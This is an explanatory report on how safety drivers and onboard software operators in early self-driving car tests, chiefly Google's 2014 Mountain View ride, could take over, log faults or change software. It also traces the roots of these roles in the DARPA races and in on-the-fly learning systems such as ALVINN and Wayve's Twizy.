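# Safety drivers and onboard engineers in early self-driving car tests: what they could and could not correct during a drive

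## Who rode in a test car and what they could change

In the mid-2010s, companies tested self-driving cars in ordinary traffic with people aboard. The safety driver sat behind the wheel, watched the road and took control when the car needed help. A second person, the software operator, often sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop and watched what the software perceived and planned. Google had 48 such cars in September 2015. Liedtke (2015), in *Google's driverless car drivers ride a career less traveled*, reported that they had driven more than two million miles over six years, more than half of it in automated mode.

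Someone using a laptop in a moving test car may not have been repairing its software. Some problems on the road require a software repair, while others only require someone to take the wheel. Telling them apart takes a rough idea of how the car drove.

### How the car drove

Before a test drive, Google had a person drive the route in a car with the same kind of sensors, and its data centres turned the recordings into a map. *Google Robocars*, an article Templeton wrote before starting to consult for Google's team in January 2011, describes the map as accurate to the centimetre, with every lane marker, kerb, sign and street light in it. During the test drive, the software compared its sensor readings with this map to work out where the car was, even without GPS.

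The software continuously repeated six steps, of which the first was locating the car and the second was sensing. *Look, No Hands* (Naone, 2011) lists the equipment on Google's early cars: a laser scanner on the roof that turned about ten times a second and covered a circle of roughly 70 metres, four radars, and a camera near the mirror for traffic lights. In the third step, the software sorted the readings into kinds of object. Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* claimed that it could detect hundreds of distinct objects at once, including a stop sign held by a crossing guard. In the fourth step, the software predicted where each object would be over the next few seconds, based partly on examples of human behaviour. *Google self-driving car coming around the corner* (2014) reported that Google used machine learning to teach the cars how people drive.

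The fifth step, planning, is easiest to follow in Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that a team led by Carnegie Mellon University built for a robot race in 2007. The team's technology director, Chris Urmson, later ran Google's project. Boss's planner drew a path down the middle of the lane and generated alternatives to the left and right of it. It then scored these on smoothness, distance from obstacles and from the centre line, and some other measures, and picked the best one that hit nothing (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009, *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*). In the sixth step, electric motors turned the steering column and worked the brake pedal.

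Suppose a road crew has put cones across part of a lane that the map still shows as open. Even if the sensors detect the cones and the software labels them correctly, the car can get stuck because every path the planner generates runs too close to one. This happened to Boss. Urmson's longer account of the car, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, gives cones that partly block a lane as an example of an obstacle the planner could fail to get around.

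### The two seats

In 2012, Brian Torcellini, who managed Google's driving programme, started self-driving on a freeway by pressing a yellow button on the console, and a synthesised voice announced "Autodriving" (*Yes, Driverless Cars Know the Way to San Jose*, 2012). In the earlier cars, according to Naone, the driver could take back control by pressing a red button, turning the steering wheel slightly or tapping the brake. Urmson (2015) explained in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* that even the small pod-like prototypes Google brought onto public roads that year had a removable steering wheel and pedals for the safety driver.

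Google told its safety drivers to use these controls at any hint of danger, so they took over in many situations that the car would have handled. On a 2010 test ride with the reporter John Markoff, the person at the wheel intervened when a cyclist ran a red light. According to *Google robocar breakthrough*, the sensor record later showed that the car had detected the bicycle and would probably have avoided it. A takeover is therefore poor evidence that the software had failed, because it shows only that the driver was unwilling to wait and see what the car would do.

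Liedtke describes a software operator typing notes about problems that needed fixing and traffic situations that engineers should study. According to Templeton's 2018 post *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, the operator also looked up at the road fairly often, could cover for the driver for a second or two, and could shout if something urgent came up. Templeton also thought a driver with a colleague alongside was less likely to drift off.

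Templeton also outlined a way to judge the crew and the car as one system. Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs rescuing once in 1,000 miles and its crew misses one in 1,000 of those moments. Together they would fail about once in a million miles, which compares well with his figure for human drivers of one police-reported accident in roughly 500,000 miles. This holds only if the car's errors and the crew's errors are independent. Templeton thought they reasonably might be, and that people may even be more alert in the complicated places where the car is weakest. But he also thought supervisors watch less closely as the car improves.

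### From prize races to a legal duty

Templeton credits Google with establishing the two-person crew and traces the practice to the teams that entered races run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the first race, announced in 2003 and held in March 2004, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a desert race the next year, and in the Urban Challenge in November 2007, the robots drove among moving traffic on a disused air base.

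Nobody rode in the cars during the Urban Challenge itself, but people did during testing. Boss, Carnegie Mellon's entry, kept its four seats, which Urmson and colleagues called important for safe and efficient testing. It also kept its ordinary driving controls, and a button returned it to human driving. Junior, Stanford University's entry, had cabin switches that let a developer give the computer the steering while keeping the throttle and brakes, as Montemerlo (2008) describes. The Boss team also had a "test software operator", who told the developers straight after each system test how their code had behaved. Google then hired from both teams, including Urmson from Carnegie Mellon and Sebastian Thrun from Stanford, and the work of riding in test cars continued there.

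When Google made its project public in October 2010, California had no statute on self-driving cars, and the usual view was that having one person ready to grab the wheel and another watching the computer made a test car legal to run. A 2012 state law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 38750*, required only the first of these people, a driver who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car and can take "immediate manual control" if the technology fails or another emergency arises. The detailed testing rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took effect on 16 September 2014, according to Government Technology. They added requirements for a training programme and a clean driving record, as Nextgov's *Self-Driving Cars are Hitting California Roads (for Testing) This September* (2014) reported. They also required a record of when and why self-driving ended, which later led to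 the state's public disengagement reports.

California law did not require the software operator. The statute mentions one driver. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows for an employee who rides along to monitor the car's performance, but its definition of a test driver covers only the person in the driver's seat. Google chose to add the second person. Liedtke wrote that the law required two test drivers per vehicle and used that to estimate that Google employed about 100 of them, so the estimate is shaky. A manufacturer with what California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* calls a "Drivered Testing Permit" must still put a test driver in the car, although California now has other arrangements for cars without one.

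### Six kinds of correction

Back to the cones. The people aboard, or their colleagues at the office, could respond in six ways, each of which reaches deeper into the system than the one before. (Remote assistance, in which someone outside the car answers its questions, came into use later.)

| Correction | With cones in the lane | First drive that it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Take over | The safety driver steers around the cones, then hands control back | The present one |
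| Log the problem | The software operator types a note about the place and what the car did | A later one, if an engineer acts on the note |
| Change a setting or switch a feature off | Someone reduces the gap that the planner must leave beside a cone, or turns off automatic steering | Possibly the present one, if the car's design allows it |
| Edit the map | Someone marks the lane as closed | Normally a later one |
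| Change the code | An engineer rewrites how the planner treats a partly blocked lane | A later one, after tests |
| Retrain a learned model | Engineers add recordings of cones to the examples and train the classifier again | A later one, after training and tests |

A takeover gets the car past these cones but doesn't change the software, so the same car would get stuck again on its next lap. The log lets engineers make a lasting repair. After each drive, Google moved the data to its servers, where engineers searched it for bugs, using the operator's notes to decide where to look. A software repair is much more useful than a single takeover because, as Templeton points out, it goes into every car in the fleet.

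It is unclear whether people in the car could change its settings during a drive. Boss kept many of its parameters in text files outside the code, which the programs read when they ran. It also had an operator's screen, which the team called TROCS, for starting and stopping the software and checking its health. With these tools, a passenger could in principle stop a program, change a parameter and restart the program during a single outing. Junior had simpler switches that took effect immediately. Both were research cars, though, and the existence of a tool is much weaker evidence than a record of someone using it in traffic.

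Templeton wrote that when construction changed a road, the occupant would have to work out what to do, "at least for the first car to encounter the change". In a test car, this fell to the safety driver. Cars that came later could get a corrected map.

Changing code took longer. The Boss team reported that its developers tried a new algorithm in simulation or on recorded data, then on the vehicle, and usually repeated this loop several times. The algorithm then went into a regular test of the whole system, held weekly for most of the project and daily before major deadlines. The team tested the car against a playbook of more than 250 driving events, because a change that improved one behaviour could make another worse without anyone noticing. A written report followed within 48 hours. A researcher on a closed site could still rewrite a few lines between two runs on the same afternoon, and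 some probably did, but that too would have been a change between drives rather than during one.

Retraining a learned model is even slower. The model's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, so engineers cannot just edit a faulty rule. They have to collect more examples, train the model again and test it as if it were new software.

Of the six, only the last four alter the system, and such a change counts as on-the-fly if it takes effect before the drive ends. A car can also change its behaviour during a drive without any change to its software. When Boss's planner failed, a recovery routine tried goals farther along the lane, then backed the car up for another look, and finally made it do a U-turn. The routine ran 17 times during the Urban Challenge final, and Urmson and colleagues say that in most cases an onlooker would have noticed nothing wrong. Twice, bugs led the software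 to treat an empty road as jammed with traffic, and Boss turned around and drove about two unnecessary miles. Boss still won. Nobody was in the car to fix the bugs, which remained in the code throughout the race.

### Drivers and engineers

What could be corrected also depended on who was in the seat, and popular accounts of this are unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) described the cars as "manned by trained software engineers who can take over in case of a problem", which confuses the driver's job with the software engineer's. Most of the test drivers Liedtke wrote about five years later had no technical background. Torcellini had a degree in political science and had worked in a drug store warehouse. Ryan Espinosa had worked in a bicycle shop, and Stephanie Villegas had been a swimming instructor, a knife sharpener and a bond trader. They had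 spotless driving records and had taken a three-week course, and those who began as contractors started at 20 dollars an hour. Their preparation would not have equipped them to rewrite a motion planner, and their job did not require it.

Engineers sometimes rode along, especially when a journalist was in the back. Urmson was at the wheel for Markoff's ride in 2010. When the reporter for Atlantic Cities rode through Mountain View in 2014, on a trip that took the car past real cones, Torcellini was in the driver's seat and Dmitri Dolgov, the head of the software team, sat beside him. Dolgov could certainly change the code, but it does not follow that he could do so from the passenger seat while the car was moving, or that he did. The question for each documented case is therefore which of the six corrections somebody actually made before the drive was over.

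## A Google test ride in Mountain View, 2014

Eric Jaffe, a reporter for The Atlantic Cities, rode through Mountain View in 2014 with Torcellini at the wheel. Dolgov, the head of software, did the software operator's job on a laptop. Torcellini took over twice, once at roadworks and once when a truck cut in. Jaffe's article is probably the best public record of a test car getting into difficulty with one of its software engineers on board.

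The project's cars drove mostly on freeways in their early years, and the team turned to city streets only about a year and a half before the ride. *Google: Driverless cars are mastering city streets* (Associated Press, 2014) reported a total of about 700,000 self-driven miles. Google's spokeswoman would say only that more than 10,000 of them were on city streets, which may be as little as one mile in seventy. The cars had become much more reliable in construction zones over the previous year, but they still needed work on merging and changing lanes. On Jaffe's ride, the car came to a construction zone where it had to change lanes.

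### The cones

The car was in the left lane of West Middlefield Road when about a dozen orange cones appeared ahead, guiding traffic to the right. It slowed down and announced "lane blocked". Nothing was coming up behind, but the car made a few false starts and did not merge. Torcellini took the wheel, steered around the cones and switched self-driving back on. Dolgov typed a note.

Dolgov told Jaffe that the car had detected the cones and tried to go around them but "wasn't confident". Of the six steps that the software repeated, sensing and classification seemed to have worked, and the trouble was in planning. Dolgov hadn't found the fault. He said the planner had been conservative "for some reason", but he was going by what he had seen on the laptop and expected the computers at the office to show more.

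Dolgov also thought it was a mild failure. Google rated the severity of every takeover, and he said that in this case the car would have got through the cones. He may have been right, but the takeover meant no one could find out on the road, and Jaffe doesn't mention anyone replaying the incident in a simulator. Dolgov later called it an example of failing gracefully, because the car had seen the cones early and slowed smoothly. He wanted a car at the limit of its abilities to act cautiously, even if it ended up stuck. That is a good policy when a safety driver can get the car moving again a few seconds later. Without a driver, a stuck car blocks the lane until someone outside it helps, so this failure was mild partly because Torcellini was there.

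### What the crew could see and press

Later accounts call the laptop display x_view. It drew Google's detailed map in grey and marked the objects the sensors had detected with coloured boxes, using purple for vehicles, red for cyclists and yellow for pedestrians. Red and green ladder shapes marked whatever was affecting the car's speed, and a flat green line showed the car's planned path. Dolgov could therefore see whether the software had detected the cones and what path it planned to take but, judging by his "for some reason", he could not see why the planner had rejected the lane change.

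The screen also had a box for comments. Newton's *I took a ride in Google's self-driving car* describes a press ride in Mountain View that May, during which a software operator, Nick Van Derpool, made a note for the engineers whenever the car moved awkwardly. He had almost nothing to write on that trip. The operator's job was still demanding, according to Steven Levy, who took a crash course in the driver's job for *License to (Not) Drive*, published by the technology site Backchannel in January 2016. Levy wrote that the operator had to keep comparing x_view with the actual road while typing in a moving vehicle, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *What It's Like to Be Behind the Wheel of Google's Self-Driving Car*. If the two didn't match, for instance because the software had missed an object, the crew ended self-driving, according to another summary of Levy's article, 9to5Google's *It takes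 four weeks to learn how not to drive*.

The steering wheel had one button to turn self-driving on and another to turn it off. The console also had a big red button, which Jaffe described as a kill switch that the team had never had to use. "If you hit this down, you have a Lexus," Van Derpool told Newton. On Google's earlier cars, pressing a red button had been an ordinary way to take over, but Levy's instructions for the Lexus were to use it only if everything else failed. The driver could also take over by steering, braking or accelerating, so the fact that the team had never used the red button doesn't show that the cars rarely needed help.

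One control did let the driver change a setting during a drive. *"Driving" the Google Self-Driving Car* (2012), a blog post about the successor to Google's Prius, describes a dashboard button that raised or lowered the car's target speed relative to the speed limit. The software capped the increase at 10 miles per hour. This was a very modest change, and engineers had built the adjustment and set its upper limit in advance, much as a carmaker does with cruise control. Jaffe doesn't mention the button, and his car kept to the speed limit.

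The software could also do more than Google let it do in traffic. "We have lots of things we turn off until we're confident," Dolgov told Jaffe, and turning right on a red light was one of them. He argued that the car would still be useful without it if it handled everything else well. Switching on such a feature during a drive would be another way to change the car's behaviour without writing code, but Jaffe doesn't say whether anyone could do this from the passenger seat. If Google kept a feature off because it didn't yet trust it, a difficult situation would be a bad time to try it.

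### From the disk to a later version

Dolgov said that after the ride the team would pull the disk out of the car and import the log of the drive. The developers would get an alert, and the cone incident would go into a database of scenarios and test cases. The team would then write a scenario in which the right answer was to change lanes, and "the next versions will have it addressed".

Developers can use the scenario to test every later version of the software on the situation that went wrong on West Middlefield Road. They can recreate the street, the cones and the nearby traffic in a simulator, put a new version in control and check whether it moves over. If they keep the test in the database, they can also use it to detect whether a change made a year later for some other purpose brings the hesitation back. Just as importantly, developers could change the code and run it in Google's simulator,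 Carcraft, over hundreds of thousands of simulated miles to see what else the change affected.

Madrigal (2017), in *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, describes this work in more detail, as it was done after Google's project had become a separate company, Waymo. The simulation team showed him a four-way stop from which the software had generated 800 variants by changing details such as when the other road users arrived and how fast they moved. The same method would work on cones, by varying their spacing and the traffic in the next lane. Most of these simulations skipped object recognition and gave the driving software the information that a pedestrian was there. They would therefore suit a planning fault like the one Dolgov suspected, but would be little help if the car had failed to detect the cones.

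Dolgov gave Jaffe no date for the repair. Three years later he told Madrigal that simulation had cut the team's development cycle from weeks in the early days to "on the order of minutes". He meant the time engineers needed to try out a change, which is only part of getting a new release into the cars. Torcellini had dealt with the cones faster than even the shorter cycle would allow.

Some corrections were much larger than the one Dolgov had in mind. Andrew Chatham, who led the mapping work, told Jaffe that two years earlier the car had made every left turn along a fixed path and adjusted only its speed. The team gradually realised that a car reaching a green light while moving follows a very different line from one that starts from a standstill. By 2014 the software recognised the difference and worked out a new path "on the fly", in Jaffe's phrase, without anyone changing the software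 during the drive.

Jaffe doesn't report whether a later version fixed the hesitation at the cones. Nearly two years after Jaffe's article, Levy had a similar problem on Google's test site. According to 9to5Google, he had to take over because cones representing a construction area made the car drive so cautiously that it almost stopped. The layout and the software were different, so the team may well have fixed the 2014 fault.

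### Why Dolgov left the software alone

Jaffe doesn't report asking Dolgov why he didn't fix the planner on the spot. Dolgov described a procedure but gave no reasons for it, so the reasons given here are inferences from the circumstances.

The simplest reason is that a patch would have come too late to help. Once Torcellini had steered around the cones, the drive could go on as before. A patch would have mattered only at the next set of cones, which another car in the fleet might reach first.

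Dolgov also had very little evidence. One log shows what the planner did at one set of cones, and several different faults could produce the same hesitation. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the planner changes lanes only when it estimates at least a 95% chance that the next lane is clear, and that here its estimate was 90%. Lowering the threshold to 85% would have let the car go around the cones. But if the cones were hiding part of the next lane from the sensors, the low estimate was justified, and with the lower threshold the car might later pull out in front of a motorcycle. An engineer would want to see many lane changes before choosing between these explanations. The Boss team's playbook of driving events guarded against this kind of side effect.

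His equipment may also have limited him. Jaffe and Newton describe the laptop only as a display with a place for notes, but this is weak evidence because neither was investigating whether it could also edit the car's code. The disk is somewhat better evidence. Dolgov expected to learn more once the log was on the office computers, so he presumably couldn't do the full analysis from his seat.

Later in the ride, the car came to another lane with cones across it and merged without help. The Google team had staged this second encounter, along with a cyclist giving an arm signal, a group of jaywalkers and a construction worker holding a stop sign, and had presumably chosen a layout that the car could manage. Jaffe reports no change to the software between the two encounters, and Dolgov had already said that the fix would come in later versions. The car was therefore probably able to merge because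 the second set of cones was easier for the same software to handle, not because anyone had repaired it during the ride.

An engineer would also be very unlikely to try out untested code with a journalist in the back seat, so Jaffe's article can't establish what Google's engineers did when they were alone. On this ride, though, the head of software saw the fault happen and wrote it down for later.

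### The utility truck

Toward the end of the ride, as the car followed the curve of a cul-de-sac, a utility truck cut it off on the left and Torcellini braked hard. Jaffe hadn't seen the truck coming, and it took him a few moments to realise that Torcellini had braked, not the car. The relief in the car suggested to Jaffe that this incident hadn't been staged.

Torcellini called it a "conservative takeover". Jaffe estimated that the software had about another second to decide whether to stop when Torcellini took over. When Jaffe asked him later, Torcellini said he thought the car would have done exactly what he did. Dolgov logged the incident and said it would be easy to simulate what the car would have done by itself. A few days later, Google's press staff emailed Jaffe to say that in the simulation the car had stopped with "room to spare".

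This was a counterfactual simulation, a method that Google also applied to takeovers across its fleet in its first report to California. The result here came from the company's press staff, and it depends on the simulator's assumptions about how the truck would move. It does agree with what Torcellini, who had been driving these cars since 2009, had said. Even if he and the simulation were right, braking was the sensible choice, because waiting another second to see what the software did would have used up much of the time he needed to stop the car himself.

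The two takeovers Jaffe reported therefore tell us different things about the car. At the cones, Torcellini did something the software was failing to do, whereas with the truck he may have prevented nothing. Urmson seemed a little disappointed to hear about them, and told Jaffe that two takeovers were unusual on a drive like this one and that much of what the car had met was "pretty benign". That makes the takeover at the cones stronger evidence against any claim that the car was ready to drive unsupervised. Roadworks are common in cities, and the car had needed a person to get past these on a mapped street in Google's home city.

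### Learning to supervise

Torcellini ran the programme that taught drivers to take over in this way. Jaffe reports that Torcellini looked for disciplined people with an eye for detail, several of whom had military backgrounds, and screened them with a driving interview. According to 9to5Google, Levy wrote that Google had turned to people who weren't engineers because it needed so many miles of driving. The best way to get the job was to know someone who already had it, and the first applicants didn't learn what the work was until Google had hired them. Torcellini told Levy that the main requirement was to be "a kick-ass driver", meaning someone who pays attention to everything and predicts what other people on the road will do.

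Levy described a four-week, full-time course, with additional training for the small prototype cars. Jaffe had reported at least a month of training in the classroom and in the car, followed by regular performance tests, while Liedtke reported three weeks. Google may have changed the course between 2014 and 2016, or the reporters may have received round numbers. A driver for Austin, Texas, recalled in an interview published by Waymo (2016) that the Austin drivers did part of their training in Mountain View.

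The trainees learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel at nine and three o'clock, with the right foot poised over a pedal. They could not text or eat. They also learned a code for each kind of takeover, such as "FOD" for foreign object or debris, which meant the driver had to steer around something like a fallen branch. Google also told them to take over when they met reckless drivers or tailgaters, who were often just curious about the car. Such takeovers are a good reason to record a code as well as the fact that the driver took control.

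Drivers didn't always keep to the posture. On a press ride in May 2014, a reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution saw the safety driver, Ryan Espinosa, use both hands to adjust the air-conditioning vents while the car steered itself. Nothing went wrong, but if he had needed to take over just then, he would have responded more slowly than a driver with both hands at the wheel.

By 2018, safety drivers across the industry typically trained for at least a month. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) reports that instructors introduced faults on a test track to see how trainees reacted. Peter Rander, a co-founder of the self-driving company Argo AI, explained that someone with a computer in the car could make the steering wheel turn hard left. So in at least some test cars, a passenger with a computer could change what the car did while it was moving,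 though the purpose was to create a fault so that the trainee would practise taking over.

### Castle

Google trained its drivers at Castle, a former air force base near Atwater in California's Central Valley, where it had a test circuit of 100 acres, according to Levy. The company also recreated situations there that had given its cars trouble on public roads.

These tests began with Stephanie Villegas, a driver and former swimming instructor who joined the project in 2011. She told Madrigal that long hours on the freeways between San Francisco and Mountain View had given her a sense of which situations would be hard for the cars. She and some engineers began to stage rare situations in a car park opposite a concert venue, using cones, dummies and children's toys as props, but they had to leave whenever there was a concert. Castle gave them a permanent place to run the tests. Villegas wrote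 no driving software, but she contributed much more than steering a car out of trouble or typing a note about it.

By 2017 the site had residential streets, expressways and cul-de-sacs, and Consumer Reports noted a railway crossing. It also had a two-lane roundabout, which the team built after its cars encountered one in Austin. The cars had already practised on a single-lane roundabout, and Villegas said the team had thought it had roundabouts covered. The team made simulated versions of the Castle roundabout, with many variations, and then put the improved software back into the cars. The people aboard in Austin could take over at the roundabout and report what had happened, but teaching the cars to handle it required building the copy and running many simulated drives.

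Madrigal also rode in a minivan at Castle during a test in which another car cut in front of it at 45 miles per hour. A safety driver sat on the left, and a software operator on the right tracked the van's performance in x_view. The team wanted to make the van brake very hard. The deceleration figures from the first run showed that it hadn't braked nearly hard enough for the test, so they ran it again several times. Madrigal saw the team change the other car's angle and approach, although the closed road, the onboard laptop and the freedom to repeat the test gave them about as good an opportunity to adjust the software between runs as a test crew could have.

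## Did anyone reprogram a car during a drive?

Dolgov saw the fault at the cones in 2014 and left the fix for the office. Someone else may still have rewritten the software from the passenger seat on another drive, as is popularly imagined. This is hard to establish because people use "reprogramming" for software changes made before the car sets off, at a stop between two runs, or while the car is moving. Only a change made while the car is moving could fix a fault during the drive on which the crew discovered it.

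### The modified Prius

The best-known story of someone tampering with a Google car's software comes from Charles Duhigg's October 2018 New Yorker article about the engineer Anthony Levandowski. Levandowski was in charge of hardware for Google's project, according to Salon (2018), which quoted part of the article. Duhigg reported that in 2011 a Google executive, Isaac Taylor, learned that Levandowski had modified the cars' software while Taylor was on paternity leave. The change let Levandowski take the cars on otherwise forbidden routes. The two men argued, and Levandowski took Taylor out in a self-driving Prius, which nearly collided with a Toyota Camry on the freeway. According to a summary by KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the Camry spun into the median and the passenger in the Prius injured his back.

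Hardly any of this comes from a named witness. Duhigg attributed the near-collision to unnamed people with knowledge of it, and his witness to the argument was an unnamed Google executive. Several outlets repeated Duhigg's story, including The Truth About Cars in *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) and Jalopnik in *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case Really Was Terrible*. Their versions don't independently confirm his, and Jalopnik presented the software change as an allegation.

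Speaking on the record about his general attitude, Levandowski told Duhigg that if your job is to advance technology, safety "cannot be your No. 1 concern". According to KQED, he also defended the near-collision as a source of data. He would be unlikely to defend an event that never happened, so the drive itself is fairly credible, but his remarks don't show what he had changed in the software.

Even by Duhigg's account, Levandowski made the change before the drive. The change removed a restriction on where the cars could go, and none of the retellings suggests that it made them drive any better. Jalopnik wrote that the car was somewhere it wasn't meant to be when the incident happened. If so, the modification may have helped cause the danger by taking the car outside the operational design domain Google had set for it. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 29 metres every second, so once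 the Camry was in trouble, the only useful corrections were steering and braking.

Jalopnik also reported that Levandowski kept using unapproved routes. If so, Google had fairly loose control over its test cars in 2011, which makes undocumented software changes in those years easier to believe.

### Coding beside the car

Engineers did work on code at the test site. Dolgov joined Stanford's Urban Challenge team in 2006 and wrote the part of Junior's planner that handled parking lots. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dmitri Dolgov*, he recalled the first time his software ran on the car. The team had laid out a small course of cones in a campus parking lot, and it was about 3 a.m. before they got the code to compile into a program the car's computer could run. Junior then did "something quite reasonable", although the code had all kinds of bugs.

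The team did this programming close to the car, but finished it before the car drove. They had no such opportunity on the day of the Urban Challenge. Many of the missions brought the cars back to an oval near the start, and each time Junior reached its checkpoint there, it drove an extra lap before leaving. Dolgov explained that the software didn't start planning the route to the next checkpoint until the car had reached the current one, and by then it was too late to change lanes for the exit. As with the bugs in Boss, the car was empty and the people who could have fixed the problem were outside, so it continued. The extra laps added up over the day, and Stanford came second.

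Google's first two years are a more promising place to look. Dolgov described a team of about a dozen people working around the clock and "hacking things together". Their goals were to drive 100,000 miles in self-driving mode and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes, including routes across the Bay Area's bridges, through the mountains around Lake Tahoe and through downtown Palo Alto. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), the team completed the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010.

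On each of the ten routes, the crew had to press the button at the start and reach the end without any human intervention, so a single takeover meant driving the whole route again. The team therefore had little reason to patch the software at the roadside and carry on. It would have made more sense to go back, work on the fault and return with a better version, but this is a guess, because neither Dolgov nor Waymo explains how the team dealt with failed attempts.

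In his recollections of Stanford and Google's early years, Dolgov doesn't mention anyone editing the driving code while a car was moving. No first-hand account of this from the DARPA races or Google's first years seems to be widely known. If one exists, it is most likely to be in a book-length history such as Alex Davies's *Driven* or Lawrence Burns's *Autonomy*.

To change ordinary code, an engineer has to edit it, compile it, stop the old program and start the new one. The safety driver has to take over for at least as long as the planner isn't running. Boss's parameters were in text files, so an engineer could have changed them without compiling, but a program that reads its parameters when it starts would still have to restart, and the safety driver would still have to take over.

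### A van that learned from its driver

In the documented cases where a car's driving software changed during a drive, nobody typed any code. The oldest of these cases is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through many weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. Pomerleau (1991) called his method training "on-the-fly" in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*.

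The network was tiny, with just under 5,000 connections. The computer shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gave 960 inputs. Each input fed into five intermediate units, and each of these fed into 30 output units that represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

During training, a person drove, and the direction in which they were steering served as the right answer for the current image. Pomerleau didn't train the network to switch on a single output unit. He trained it to produce a hill of activity centred on the correct direction, so that a unit at distance *d* from that direction had the target value

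*x* = e^(−*d*²/10).

If the right direction lay halfway between two units, for instance, both had a target of 0.98, the next unit on each side 0.80, and the one after that 0.54. The computer steered by the centre of the hill that the output values formed. Two slightly different views of the road then required only slightly different outputs, which made the task easier to learn.

Copying the driver in this simple way causes two problems. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of recovering after drifting to one side. On a long straight stretch, it trains on nearly the same image over and over, which overwrites what it had learned about curves until it always steers straight ahead.

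Pomerleau made up for the lack of recoveries by simulating them. The software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to show what the camera would have seen from up to 1.75 metres off course. It then worked out how the driver's steering would have to change from each position. Including the original, each image produced 15 training examples.

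To stop the network from losing what it had learned, he kept a store of 200 examples. Whenever 15 new ones arrived, they replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five others chosen at random. The driver could correct the network's faults but could also introduce new ones by briefly steering the wrong way, which added bad examples to the store. The random replacements were meant to clear these out.

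After each replacement, the computer went through all 200 examples once and adjusted the weights. The network needed about 50 rounds, which took about five minutes while the person drove at about 4 miles per hour. That works out to one camera image every six seconds and a training drive of about a third of a mile. The network could then steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road where it had not been trained.

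Training on the fly was faster than Pomerleau's previous method, which used 1,200 artificial road images. Generating them took about six hours of computing, and training took another 45 minutes on the van's onboard supercomputer. If the artificial roads were less curved than the real one, the network failed on sharp bends. Correcting that would have meant generating more images, whereas with training on the fly a person could correct it by driving around the bend.

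Training ALVINN therefore counts as an on-the-fly change, since the new weights could take effect on the same outing. But as Pomerleau describes it, the weights changed while the person was steering, and the network took over afterwards. ALVINN learned only to steer along a road. Pomerleau trained separate networks for different kinds of road, such as a dirt track, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. These networks steered the van for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the van came to a difficult intersection. He was still planning to add the ability to choose which way to turn there.

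### Takeovers as a training signal

Nearly three decades after ALVINN learned from a person's steering, a team connected with the British company Wayve built a car that learned from its safety driver's takeovers. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the car, a small two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera on the roof and a single onboard computer. The team drove it on a 250-metre private road.

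The method was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to get more of a numerical reward. Here the reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the system collected the most reward by travelling as far as possible before a takeover. Nobody told the system where the lane was or what the correct steering angle was.

The system had two parts. The actor chose the steering angle and target speed. The critic estimated how much reward would follow from choosing action *a* in situation *s*, a number written *Q*(*s*, *a*). Training pushed this estimate toward

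*r* + 0.9 × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation and *a*′ is the action that the actor would choose there. After a takeover the second term is zero, because no more reward can follow, so the critic learns to give low values to the actions that led up to it. The actor then shifts toward actions that the critic rates more highly.

To discover better actions, the system also had to try some that it didn't yet rate highly, so the team added random variation to the car's controls during training. Kendall and colleagues note that wider variation explores more possibilities but is harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

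When the car left its lane and couldn't recover, the driver took over and put it back in the centre, which took about ten seconds. Meanwhile, the computer ran 250 rounds of training in about 25 seconds. As with ALVINN, the weights changed while the software wasn't driving. The new weights took effect on the next attempt, less than a minute after the mistake. This is probably the fastest documented change to a car's driving software after a takeover.

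On this road, the car needed a takeover about every 7 metres when it acted at random, and about every 23 metres when it drove straight ahead at a constant speed. A network trained directly on camera images still needed one takeover in the test after 35 attempts over 37 minutes of training. A version that first compressed each image into a short numerical summary learned to drive the whole road after 11 attempts and 15 minutes. These are the best results for each method, though, and an attempt ended if the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour. The team had also tuned the learning algorithm's settings in a simulator beforehand, so the 15 minutes leave out a good deal of engineering.

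The driver could also give an "undo" command, which erased an attempt and restored the network to its earlier state. The team needed it because drivers also take over for reasons other than a mistake by the car, most often because someone else wanted to use the road. If a learning system had counted Torcellini's braking for the utility truck in Mountain View as a failure, it would have penalized driving that may have been good. Google could check that takeover in a simulator afterwards, but a driver with an undo command has to decide immediately whether the car made a mistake.

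A real car had learned on board before the Twizy did. Kendall and colleagues credit a 2007 experiment by Martin Riedmiller, Michael Montemerlo and Hendrik Dahlkamp, in which a car learned to follow a path of GPS points in an area without obstacles. Montemerlo also led the software work on Junior, Stanford's car in that year's Urban Challenge.

### Why this works for lane following

Staying in a lane suits this kind of learning because feedback comes constantly. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) classes lane keeping as a simple control task and notes that researchers almost always reward the system immediately, according to its distance from the centre line. ALVINN had a correct steering direction for every image. The Twizy's only feedback was the driver's takeovers, but at the start these came every few metres. The car was moving at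 walking pace on an empty road, and each mistake took up ten seconds of the driver's time.

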